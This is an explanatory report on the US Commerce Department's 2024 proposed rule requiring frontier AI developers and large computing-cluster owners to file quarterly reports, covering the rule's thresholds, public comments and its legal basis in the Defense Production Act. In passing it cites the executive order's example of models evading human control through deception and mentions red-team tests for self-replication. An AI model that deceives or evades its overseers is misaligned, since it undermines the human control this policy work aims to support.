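# Public comments on the 2024 US proposal to make AI developers and computing-cluster owners report to the Commerce Department

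## What the 2024 proposal would have required

On 11 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls and surveys defence-related industry, proposed a reporting rule for advanced artificial intelligence. A company that trained a very large AI model or acquired a very large computing cluster would have had to notify BIS every quarter, then answer its questions about safety tests, security and plans. Anyone could comment until 11 October. The trade associations, think tanks, campaign groups and AI safety organisations that commented disagreed about whether BIS had the legal power to impose the rule, how often companies should report, which companies the rule should cover, what the reports should contain, and whether the government could keep them confidential. BIS never issued a final rule.

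### The order and the survey that came first

The proposal carried out section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, in which President Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring two sets of reports. The first set was from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". These companies had to describe their training activities and the security around them, and report the results of red-team testing, in which testers try to make a model fail or reveal dangerous capabilities. They also had to state who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them. (Model weights are the numerical parameters of a trained neural network, and anyone who copies them has the model.) The second set was from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large-scale computing cluster, who had to report its existence,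 location and computing power.

The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data, and works across a wide range of contexts. Such models are generally trained by self-supervision, which means they learn by predicting parts of the data from other parts. The model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or be easily modified to do so. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model with such a capability counts even if its safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests.

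Biden cited the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute on industrial supply for national defence, as his authority. BIS relied on section 705 of the act, which lets the government demand reports and records from companies, including for studies of American industry's ability to support national defence. Commenters disagreed over whether section 705 allows the government to impose an ongoing reporting duty on AI developers.

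The 90-day deadline was 28 January 2024. Two days earlier, BIS sent a mandatory questionnaire to the companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the survey the same day at Stanford's Hoover Institution. She said companies would have to tell her department whenever they trained a new large language model and share the safety data "so we can review it". *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, an article reposted by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, noted that she did not say what the government might do with the information. The following Monday, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) listed the task as complete, stating that officials had used the DPA to compel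 reports on the most powerful systems and on the clusters able to train them.

Little else about the survey is public, and BIS did not name any recipients when it described the survey that September. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* lists major AI developers and compute providers among the respondents. By late October, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), companies had told the department about red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and the clusters they held. The government was therefore already getting the kind of information the rule was about. But a single questionnaire could not meet the order's demand for reports "on an ongoing basis". BIS came to call it a "pilot survey" in its *Commerce Proposes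 Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), and the proposed rule was to be the permanent version.

### What a proposed rule is

A proposed rule is not legally binding. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies make regulations, an agency ordinarily publishes the terms or substance of a proposed rule, cites its legal authority, and invites written comments. It must consider the relevant points people raise before it can issue a final rule with the force of law. The comments go into a public file called a docket, numbered BIS-2024-0047 for this rulemaking. The 30-day comment period was a common length, but short for a rule of this importance. BIS classed the proposal as a "significant regulatory action" under Executive Order 12866, which recommends a comment period of at least 60 days, according to the official chart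 *Reg Map 2020* (2020).

The Federal Register's *New Submit a Formal Comment Feature* (2014) tells users that an agency's assessment of comments involves more than counting how many people are for or against a proposal. Agencies usually reply to comments in the text of the final rule, but BIS never published one, so any replies it drafted to these comments were not published that way.

### Who would have had to report, and when

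BIS set out the proposal in the Federal Register (2024) as a new section, 702.7, in part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 702 already governs the surveys BIS sends to industries that matter for defence. Under the existing text, a company does not have to report to BIS until it receives a survey or other request. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares For An AI Warfare Future* (2024), published within a day of the proposal, noted that section 702.7 would have made reporting automatic, requiring companies to report without being asked.

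The reporting duty would have applied to any "covered U.S. person", which BIS defined broadly as any US citizen or permanent resident, any entity organised under US law (including its foreign branches), and any individual located in the United States. The definition also covered universities and non-profit research centres but, as Winston & Strawn noted, did not mention foreign subsidiaries. Few of these persons would have had anything to report, because the duty began only with an "applicable activity", and BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

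The proposal covered two "applicable activities." One was conducting an AI training run that used more than 10^26 computational operations in total. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, and BIS counted a multiplication followed by an addition, a step that neural networks repeat many times, as two. The article that Stanford reposted mistakenly gives this threshold as a rate per second, which is how the other threshold is measured. "Training" covered fine-tuning as well as the initial run.

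The other activity was acquiring, developing or "coming into possession of" a large-scale computing cluster. The machines had to be transitively connected, meaning that each could reach every other directly or through other machines, over data-centre networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. Their combined theoretical maximum had to exceed 10^20 operations per second for AI training. BIS added the words "without sparsity" because chip makers also quote a higher speed for calculations in which the chip skips zeros, and BIS wanted the lower number. A cluster running at a full 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

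Biden's order set interim thresholds to apply until Commerce set its own. BIS kept the main threshold for models but left out the much lower one of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which it planned to cover in a separate survey. For clusters, the order covered machines in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second. BIS raised the link speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre, so a cluster spread over several sites could qualify if its connections were fast enough.

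BIS said in its commentary that it intended the requirements for dual-use foundation models, but the operative text used only a computing threshold as the trigger. A company planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations would have had to notify BIS whether or not it thought its model could do anything dangerous. The longer definition of a dual-use foundation model, which includes criteria about parameters and weapons, would have applied later, when BIS sent its questions.

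Companies would have had to email notifications on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, each covering the activities they planned for the next six months. Because notifications were due every three months, a company would normally have reported the same planned training run at least twice.

After a notification BIS would send questions, and a series of clocks would start:

| Step | Time allowed to the company |
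|---|---|
| Answer BIS's questions | 30 calendar days from receiving them |
| Correct a notification or answer that BIS finds incomplete | 14 calendar days from BIS's notice, repeated until complete |
| Answer follow-up questions that clarify earlier answers | 7 calendar days, with extensions on request |

The proposal set no deadline for BIS to send questions after a company's notification, and no limit on the number of rounds. Once a company had reported an applicable activity, it would have had to keep filing after the activity stopped, affirming each quarter that it had nothing to report. After seven consecutive affirmations, it could have stopped filing until it had a new activity to report.

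### What BIS would have asked

BIS did not publish a questionnaire. The proposed text instead lists four topics that the questions "must address, but may not be limited to":

1. ongoing or planned work on training, developing or producing dual-use foundation models, and the physical and cyber protections for the training process;
2. who owns and possesses the model weights, and the measures that protect them;
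3. results from red-team tests, and what the company has done to meet its safety objectives, such as mitigations that improve those results;
4. other information on the safety and reliability of the models, or on activities or risks that raise national security concerns.

BIS presented all four as requirements of section 4.2(a)(i) of the order, but that section contains only the first three. The fourth, which is the broadest, seems to be BIS's own addition.

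The clause on red-teaming also differs from Biden's order, which tied red-teaming results to testing guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce Department agency. Until that guidance existed, companies were to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and on a model's ability to copy or spread itself. BIS repeated this list when it explained its reasons for the proposal, but section 702.7 itself refers only to "relevant AI red-team testing". It does not specify which tests are relevant or require companies to run any.

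The order had required reporting of a cluster's location and computing power, but none of the four topics covers either. BIS would have had to ask for this information under the open-ended wording. A cloud provider that trained no models of its own would have received questions on topics that mostly did not apply to it.

If a company did not comply, existing regulations would allow the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue a subpoena and the government to ask a court to enforce it. Wilful failure to answer a survey or other request for information carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Winston & Strawn doubted that the new section had "significant bite", since it contained no penalty of its own. Refusing to answer BIS's questions would surely count as refusing a request for information. It is less clear whether failing to send the first notification would, because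 at that point BIS has not requested anything from the company in particular. The proposal also defined "knowledge", using a broad definition from export control law that includes being aware that something is highly probable. Winston & Strawn found this ominous, but the word appears nowhere else in the proposed section, so it is hard to tell why BIS defined it.

### One training run, from first notice to last

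Suppose the rule had been in force throughout 2025, and a company that had never filed before planned a training run above the threshold from 1 August to 20 September. The company already had the cluster it would use and planned nothing else on that scale. The dates on which BIS writes to the company are invented, but the deadlines follow from the text of the proposed rule.

| Date | What the company sends | Reason |
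|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | Nothing | The six-month window closes on 15 July, before the run |
| 15 April 2025 | First notification | The window now runs to 15 October |
| 31 May 2025 | Answers to questions | BIS sent them on 1 May |
| 24 June 2025 | Corrected answers | BIS called them incomplete on 10 June |
| 8 July 2025 | Clarifications | BIS asked for them on 1 July |
| 15 July 2025 | Second notification | The run is still ahead |
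| 15 October 2025 | Third notification | The run took place in the third quarter |
| 15 January 2026 | First affirmation of no activity | Nothing happened in the fourth quarter and nothing is planned |
| 15 July 2027 | Seventh and last affirmation | Seven quarters have passed |

BIS would have learned of this run 108 days before it began and had a full set of answers more than three weeks before. The company would have filed three notifications and seven affirmations over 27 months for a run of about seven weeks. BIS could have sent questions after each notification, so the exchange of May to July might have been repeated after 15 July and again after 15 October, when BIS could have asked about the finished model.

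The row for 15 October assumes that quarterly reports would have covered activity during the quarter as well as planned activity, as BIS described them in its commentary. The operative sentence on timing mentions only plans for the following six months. If reports had covered only those plans, the company would have had nothing to notify BIS about on 15 October 2025. Its first affirmation would have been due that day and its last on 15 April 2027. A final rule would presumably have resolved the ambiguity.

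### Why BIS wanted the information

BIS justified the proposal in terms of military supply. It argued in the Federal Register notice that manufacturers already use AI to make aircraft, tanks and missile launchers more manoeuvrable and accurate, and to help satellites and radar pick signals out of noise. Security software also uses AI to respond faster to cyberattacks. BIS said dual-use foundation models could improve all of these, and that the American defence industry would have to use such models to stay competitive because foreign governments and industries were working to build them into their own defences. Under the DPA, international competitiveness counts as part of the ability to support national defence.

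According to BIS, the government needs four kinds of information. It needs to know how many companies are building these models, or have the hardware to, so that it can decide whether to stimulate development. It needs to know how the companies train and test the models, because one that behaves unpredictably inside a weapon or a vehicle could kill someone. It needs to know how well the models are protected, because it could hardly rely on one that an enemy can disable or manipulate. And it needs to know what dangerous capabilities developers have found, so that it can prepare for adversaries or terrorists who use the models to make weapons.

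Counting suppliers is close to what BIS has always done in its surveys, and Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran the agency, presented the rule as building on its "long history" of defence industrial base surveys. Collecting information about dangerous capabilities looks more like public safety regulation. BIS linked the two by arguing that the government might have to invest in the defence industry to counteract those capabilities, or ensure that safeguards against theft and misuse are in place. That connection is real, but less direct than the one between a missile and its parts.

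BIS invited comments on every aspect of the proposal and asked specifically about three. It asked whether quarterly notification was the right frequency and whether some other arrangement would get it timely information, and argued that fixed dates would let companies plan. It acknowledged that the information would be "extremely sensitive" and asked how it should collect and store it. It also asked about the technical thresholds for models and clusters, which Biden had told the department to update regularly. Commenters also raised BIS's legal authority, which it had not specifically asked about.

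### Other laws for comparison

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Other governments have passed reporting duties, and three of these laws allow a comparison between what commenters asked for and what legislators chose. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It binds developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold BIS proposed, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, covers large developers of frontier models and will take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, some six weeks before BIS published its proposal, but its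 duties for general-purpose models have applied only since 2 August 2025. It binds any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a category it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the BIS figure. The US federal government has moved away from such requirements. The White House (2025) told the Commerce Department, which had drafted the 2024 proposal, to list "onerous" state AI laws, and a 2026 executive order relies on voluntary oversight of advanced models.

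## Who commented and what they wanted

The proposal drew only 50 comments by the October deadline, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*. The firm took the low number as a sign that BIS would issue a final rule within months, but that forecast was wrong. The count is unconfirmed, and agencies can keep posting comments after a deadline, but 50 is plausible for a rule that would have applied to so few companies.

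Twelve organisations, about a quarter of Hinckley Allen's total, publicised their comments on their own websites. One is a company, Hugging Face (2024), which runs a site where developers share AI models and data. It added its comment to a public collection of its policy documents that October. The other eleven are advocacy groups, trade associations and research organisations, and this section compares only those. One wanted BIS to withdraw the rule, four wanted a lighter or differently aimed reporting duty, and six wanted BIS to adopt the rule and add to it. These numbers are a poor guide to the docket as a whole, because a group that campaigns on AI policy has more reason than a company to publicise its comment.

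The companies that would have had to report are therefore hard to find in the public record. There is no public sign of a comment from the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body set up by leading AI developers, or from BSA, a software trade association. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia or IBM filed in their own names, or whether universities, civil-liberties groups or the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), another trade association, commented.

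Companies could also keep part of a comment secret. The Federal Register notice allowed commenters to put business secrets in a file whose name began with "BC" if they justified the secrecy, cited a legal basis for it and supplied a public version in a file whose name began with "P". BIS would treat any file with neither prefix as public. Each confidential comment should therefore have a public version on the docket, though that version may lack the most informative passages.

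### The case for withdrawing the rule

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market advocacy group, was the only one of the eleven commenters to ask BIS to drop the proposal. It filed its comment on 7 October and explained its position in a press release the same day.

The foundation objected mainly to Biden's use of the DPA, which it regards as a law for emergencies. It argued that AI is not an emergency. A year earlier it had started an Emergency Powers Reform Project, and it believes that letting presidents use emergency powers for ordinary policy weakens the separation of powers and puts individual rights at risk. It pointed to earlier uses of the DPA for purposes unrelated to defence, and called the administration's actions "a dangerous precedent".

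BIS described the reports as a way to assess the industry, but the foundation saw them as a way to control it. The foundation feared that a reporting duty with no end date would slow innovation and expose companies' proprietary information. Thomas Kimbrell, an investigative analyst there, wanted the government to work with the private sector instead, as he said it had done in past successful technological advances.

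Amending the rule would not have resolved the main objection, because even an annual report on a shorter form would have rested on the same statute. BIS could have addressed the practical complaints by reducing the paperwork and tightening security while keeping the rule. It expected only "well-resourced technology companies" to bear the burden. The foundation did not explain in its press release how the government would learn about a dangerous model from a company that preferred not to collaborate.

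### The case for a lighter or differently aimed duty

Three trade associations filed comments on the last day. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, filed *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents internet, computer and telecommunications companies that by its own count employ nearly half a million people, filed *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which has nearly 400 members in fields such as academic publishing, financial information and software, filed *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024).

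None of the three asked BIS to withdraw the rule. CCIA wrote that it appreciated the effort to ensure dual-use foundation models are safe and reliable, and offered its comments in support. SIIA endorsed the balance that Biden's order struck between safety and competitiveness. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was less enthusiastic, as it did not discuss the purpose of the reports and doubted that BIS had justified asking for them every quarter.

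They argued that BIS would get better information by asking for less. Preparing a single report would take time from the staff who run a company's computing infrastructure, build and test its models, and forecast customers' demand for computing, and from the lawyers who advise them. BIS would then have to read the reports, and CCIA warned of the burden on the agency. SIIA argued that too much data could make the whole collection less useful. In their view, a few well-chosen questions once or twice a year would take less of engineers' time and give officials a manageable amount to read.

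All three associations also wanted BIS to protect the reports from disclosure and to explain more clearly what companies had to file. CCIA suggested that good safeguards would build trust between BIS and industry, which matters because BIS has to rely on what companies tell it. SIIA, whose members operate in several countries, asked BIS to align with the European Union's forthcoming code of practice for general-purpose AI and with the work of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, so that companies would not have to answer similar questions in different forms.

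The point about officials' time is good, because BIS had not limited how many questions it could ask. SIIA's worry about start-ups is less convincing, at least for the near future, because a start-up would need an enormous amount of computing power before it had anything to report.

Few companies seem to have commented publicly, but SIIA probably passed some of their experience on to BIS. The association asked for changes to questions about pausing development, the role of outside evaluators and benchmark scores. The proposed text mentions none of these subjects. SIIA also referred to "the survey" and to what developers had done since BIS issued it. Most likely, some of its members had answered the mandatory questionnaire of January 2024 and told the association what was in it.

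In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation did not object to quarterly reports. The center, part of a Washington think tank called the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, wrote that data on the AI industry would help the government understand what American companies can do and where they are vulnerable. But it thought BIS would collect data on the wrong models, because a threshold based on computing power could catch a large model that poses little danger and miss a smaller one that poses a lot. The center also worried that the many informal contributors to open-source projects might be unable to say who "owns" or "possesses" a model.

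It asked BIS to decide which models to cover based on their performance, and to adjust the reporting duty for open-source developers. The second change would lighten the rule, but the first might not, because a performance threshold could bring in companies whose models were trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

### The case for a stronger rule

The groups that wanted more from BIS mostly work on the risks of advanced AI, and they saw the reports as an early warning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has worked on these risks since 2000. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, who signed its comment (MIRI, 2024), wrote that they were mainly concerned with the technology of the coming years and with helping the government and society prepare for rapid advances. They also wanted officials to have a clear picture of current systems,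 their risks and what developers do to reduce them.

MIRI wrote that the information might be crucial for "being able to prevent or halt dangerous AI development", a purpose that BIS had not claimed. BIS had justified the rule by the needs of the defence industry and proposed no power to stop anyone from training a model. MIRI and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, at opposite ends of the debate, both thought reporting could lead to control over AI development. The foundation feared government control, while MIRI hoped reporting would make a certain kind of control possible.

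The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had a similar purpose. Chaudhry (2024), writing for the institute in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, called the rule "a promising first step" towards protecting the public from dangerous capabilities. He worried that a quarterly form would miss a lot. Capabilities can appear unpredictably and within days. A company might also leave out unusual test results, or describe them in a way that suits it, while its own researchers see a problem and are afraid to speak. He therefore wanted BIS to be told sooner, see more of the underlying data, and have sources other than the company's official account.

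Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, argued that AI was improving quickly and that the government needed information in time to prepare for threats to national security and public safety. Its five recommendations called for BIS to talk to developers' employees, collect companies' forecasts as well as their test results, and receive summaries that non-experts could understand.

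The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) is the most favorable to BIS's design. The center, an advocacy group, commended a "well-designed process", backed the quarterly schedule and agreed with BIS that compliance would cost little compared with training large models or running large clusters. It thought the reports would show whether innovation was keeping up with military needs and whether companies tested models before releasing them. But it warned that companies under commercial pressure might still release models too early, and that only required safety measures or clearer legal liability would change their incentives. It also said the rule would fail without enough resources and good communication between departments, and suggested regular meetings with the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence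 Office.

Two research organisations broadly supported the rule and suggested changes. METR, a non-profit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, submitted *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024). METR thought the rule would give the government "critical visibility" into the largest models and clusters, and praised it as "thoughtfully limited in scope". It proposed changes to one clause, suggested some tests that BIS could ask about, and recommended better security for the reports. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), focused more on who could give and receive information. The institute wanted company staff and outside evaluators to be able to report to BIS, and wanted BIS to pass important safety information on to others who could use it.

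The proposed additions varied widely. METR's amendments would have required little change to the rule BIS wrote. Chaudhry proposed a national registry of large collections of AI chips, followed by technical checks on where the chips were. He conceded that some of his further proposals on chips might fall outside the powers the order gave BIS. Every addition would also have given officials more to read, and the trade associations thought officials would already have too much. The groups that wanted additions would reply that a late or one-sided report is worse than a long one. But apart from the Center for AI Policy, they said little about the staff BIS would need.

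### Where each organisation stood

The table shows where the eleven organisations stood on the five main disputes. "Silent" means an organisation took no position. For the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, the Center for AI Policy, Palisade Research and IAPS, the entries are based on their published summaries, and their full comments may cover more. The other seven published their comments in full.

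| Organisation | Legal authority | Frequency | Coverage | Content | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Prosperity Foundation | Misuse of emergency powers | Objects to indefinite reporting | Silent | Silent | Fears for proprietary information |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Silent | Annual | Silent | More specific instructions | Secure storage; FOIA exemption |
| CCIA | Silent | Semi-annual or annual | Consistent counting of compute; list of exempt activities | Essential data only; consult industry on questions | Published security protocols; FOIA exemption |
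| SIIA | Accepts BIS's delegated role | Semi-annual or annual | Industry's method of counting compute | Narrower questions; room to explain answers | Isolated storage; clarity on FOIA |
| Center for Data Innovation | Silent | Silent | Performance thresholds | Adjust questions for open-source models | Silent |
| Chaudhry, Future of Life Institute | Silent on the rule itself | Quarterly, plus reports within a week of unforeseen behaviour | Registry of large chip collections | Raw test data; evaluators' profiles; staff channel | Silent on stored reports |
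| MIRI | Silent | Quarterly, plus prompt reports of unplanned runs | Keep compute threshold and update it | Add computing clusters as a topic | Three tiers of secrecy |
| Center for AI Policy | Congress should authorise the rule explicitly | Quarterly | Compute as an interim threshold | Clearer list of required information | Encrypted file sharing |
| Palisade Research | Silent | Add reports within five days of major advances | Silent | Forecasts; staff interviews; plain summary | Silent on stored reports |
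| METR | Silent | Silent | Approves the limited scope | Name the dangerous-capability tests | Encryption; access controls; rules on sharing |
| IAPS | Silent | Add ad hoc reports | Silent | Reports from staff and third parties | Criteria for sharing with other bodies |

The legal authority column has the fewest entries. Most commenters kept to the questions BIS had asked, and none of those was about its legal authority. A trade association that didn't raise the issue may still have doubted that the rule was lawful, since an association that wants easier terms from a regulator has a reason not to start by denying the regulator's power to act.

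Commenters agreed more on security than on anything else. METR and the Center for AI Policy supported the rule, while CCIA and SIIA wanted it scaled back, but all four thought BIS needed something safer than ordinary email for receiving the reports. Groups on both sides also doubted that computing power was a good measure of danger. MIRI and the Center for Data Innovation both considered it a rough measure, but MIRI wanted to keep it until someone found a better one.

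### Similar passages in the trade associations' comments

The comments from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and SIIA are very similar in several places. All three groups divided BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year by 15 companies to get 333 hours each, although 15 was the top of BIS's range. Each said the true figure would be higher, citing its members or industry experience, but none gave its own figure. All three complained that BIS had not made clear whether a company must keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. All three also raised the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request federal records.

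The proposal itself could explain much of this similarity. Commenters who answered BIS's three questions were bound to cover the same subjects in much the same order. Anyone calculating the burden on one company would do the same division. The uncertainty about repeat reports is a flaw in the drafting that a careful lawyer at each association could have found independently.

That explanation works less well for some passages that CCIA and SIIA share. Both wrote of "various methodologies" for "calculating compute usage" and asked for consistency in how companies measure and report it. Both recommended the Frontier Model Forum's "proposed methodology principles" and cited the same short paper, though BIS had not mentioned the Forum. Both also called for "data minimization standards" and told BIS to expect changes in benchmarks and in "threat models" (accounts of who might cause harm and how).

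The two associations probably drew on a common source for at least part of their comments. A company that belonged to both might have sent them the same notes, the associations might have exchanged drafts, or each might have worked from the Forum's paper. The wording doesn't show which happened, and none would be improper, since trade associations often work together on comments. But because of the likely overlap, the three associations' claims that BIS had underestimated the work are weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, especially since none of them published the hours its members expected to spend.

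The same caution applies to the groups on the other side. Chaudhry, Palisade Research and IAPS asked for a way for employees to report directly to BIS. They and MIRI wanted companies to report some developments between quarterly reports. Their wording differs more than the trade associations' does, but the organisations belong to a small field whose members read one another's work.

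## Whether the Defense Production Act allowed the rule

A federal agency can regulate only where Congress has authorised it to, so BIS needed a statute as well as a president's order. Of the eleven organisations whose comments are compared above, only the Americans for Prosperity Foundation argued that it lacked one. The objection was more common outside the docket. Prominent Republican officials raised it soon after Biden issued his order, and Ashley Mehra, a Yale law student writing for the free-market Mercatus Center, set it out at length in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025). No court ever ruled on it. Based on the act's wording, BIS had a good case for most of the questions it wanted to ask, but a weak one for the rest.

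### How BIS derived its power

BIS started from section 705 of the DPA, which lets the President obtain information, require reports and inspect records "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this power includes gathering information for "industry studies" of how well American industry can support the national defense.

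The act defines "national defense" broadly, to include military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". The original 1950 definition covered only military and atomic energy operations, according to Mehra, and Congress added energy production in 1980. The notes in the U.S. Code show that Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994. It added "critical infrastructure protection and restoration" in 2003, in the same law that added the sentence on industry studies.

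The act gives these powers to the President. President Obama delegated the relevant ones to the Commerce Department in Executive Order 13603 of 2012, and the department passed them down to BIS. That delegation did not depend on Biden's AI order, so it stayed in force when Trump rescinded that order in 2025. The last step in the legal argument was BIS's factual claim that the defence industry would come to rely on dual-use foundation models.

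In the Federal Register, BIS quoted only the first sentence of the act's definition of national defense. It left out the second, which includes critical infrastructure protection and would have supported its case. A model that can automatically find and exploit software flaws threatens power grids and banks whether or not any arms manufacturer uses it. The Center for AI Policy suggested that BIS mention critical infrastructure in the final rule, since both the act and Biden's order do.

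### Whether there had to be an emergency

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation had raised its objection about emergency powers with Congress before BIS proposed the rule. In *Preventing Abuse of the Defense Production Act*, Schmidt and Kimbrell (2024), two of the foundation's staff, told a House subcommittee that Congress meant such powers to be temporary. They wrote that by treating AI as an emergency, Biden "fabricates a never-ending crisis" and takes over economic powers that the Constitution reserves for Congress. They quoted a letter in which the attorneys general of 20 states argued that the act allows the government to promote production, "not to gatekeep and regulate emerging technologies".

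BIS did not claim there was an emergency, and section 705 does not require one. The statement of policy in the Defense Production Act (DPA) calls on agencies responsible for defence purchasing to "continuously assess" domestic industry "under both peacetime and emergency conditions". Even Mehra, who also describes the DPA as an emergency statute, quotes a passage about meeting defence needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency".

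Section 705 does not require the President to identify a danger before the government uses it, though Congress wrote such a requirement into another part of the act. Section 708 lets the government arrange voluntary agreements among companies only after the President finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programmes. Trump made such a finding about munitions production in an order printed in the Federal Register (2026).

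When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Defense Production Act in 1992, he said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data on the industrial base would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses. The lawyer Charlie Bullock recalls the remark in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024), a defence of the rule's legality for the Institute for Law & AI. But in 2003 Congress amended section 705 to mention industry studies explicitly, and President George W. Bush signed the law.

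The emergency objection is therefore more convincing as a reason to change the act than as an interpretation of it. Schmidt and Kimbrell complained that the act's "broad definition" of national defense left it open to abuse, and they urged Congress to tighten it. Congress would hardly need to do that if the existing definition already ruled out what Biden had done.

### One survey or a standing duty

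The foundation also objected that the reporting would be "ongoing and indefinite", and past practice supports this objection. Bullock concedes that presidents have used section 705 mainly for one-off surveys of particular industries, each leading to a written assessment. One such survey, in 1994, covered the artificial intelligence industry.

BIS said in the Federal Register that it carries out its usual surveys at the request of bodies such as the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA. Most ask about employment, supply chains, finances, production and research, and the answers help officials compare companies' performance and notice when the country is losing the ability to make something. Some include "a few non-standard questions". The proposed rule would have used the same paperwork approval, but it had no end date or final assessment, and its questions were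 mostly non-standard.

BIS collects one compulsory report every year under the DPA. American companies that sell arms abroad must tell it about "offsets" worth more than $5 million, which are side deals in which the seller promises the buying country something extra, such as work for local factories. This shows that a recurring report can fit within the act. But the offset reports have their own section in the U.S. Code (2023), where Congress specifically told the Commerce Department to require them, so an opponent could argue that Congress asks for regular reports when it wants them.

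The wording of section 705 still favours BIS. A power to require "reports" by "regulation" would be odd if it allowed only one-off questionnaires, since regulations normally set standing rules. Under the 2003 sentence, the President's authority "includes" industry studies, so it need not be limited to them. The policy of continuous assessment also supports BIS, although it is addressed to agencies that buy for defence, and a statement of policy confers no power.

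Section 705 also contains two safeguards that neither side seems to have discussed. According to PolicyRisk's *Investigations; Records; Reports; Subpoenas; Right to Counsel* (2026), the President must have rules ensuring that the proper officials define an inquiry's purpose before it begins, and that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. BIS could have met the second fairly easily, because AI companies were already sharing some safety information voluntarily but chose what to share and when. The first is harder to reconcile with a list of topics that BIS's questions "may not be limited to". If BIS had asked about something far from those topics, a company could have objected that nobody had defined the question's purpose in advance.

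### Whether safety questions belong in a defence statute

Mehra makes the most developed case against the order. She accepts that section 705, read alone, "would grant the president significant discretion" to make AI developers report. But the reports must serve the administration of the act, and in her view the act is meant to keep goods and services critical to defence available. Presidents have used it for weapons, minerals, pipelines, vaccines and ventilators. She argues that AI is not in short supply and that Biden wanted information about it to design future regulation. She adds that under *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 appeals court decision on one of President Clinton's orders, a president relying on a broadly worded statute must show a clear "nexus" between his order and the statute's purposes.

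Her evidence about purpose is weaker than her legal test. The aims she attributes to the reporting duty include ethical development, labels on AI-generated content, and preventing bias and job losses. Those phrases come from the opening sections of Biden's order, not from section 4.2, which created the duty. She also does not address BIS's explanation of the rule, which was published four months before her brief and concerns military equipment, cyberattacks and weapons. The government also does not need to prove a shortage before studying an industry, because the study may be meant to find out whether one exists.

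Mehra also concedes that courts would probably defer to President Trump if he ordered AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Her list of lawful uses of the act includes requiring developers to evaluate their models and train them to counter cyberattacks on defence networks. BIS proposed less than that, since its rule would not have required anyone to run a test. Much of the disagreement is thus about how a president justifies asking for the information.

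Some of the questions BIS planned to ask fit the defence purpose better than others. Counting developers and clusters is an ordinary way to study industrial capacity, and a military buyer has obvious reasons to ask about reliability and security.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to fit within the act. Whether a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon is closely related to homeland security, which the act's definition of national defense includes. But such a test reveals little about the capabilities of American industry, which the 2003 sentence allows the government to study. BIS would have had to rely on the general power to collect information for administering the act, and explain which of the act's tools the answers would help it use. It argued that the government might have to invest in countermeasures, but that is only a partial explanation.

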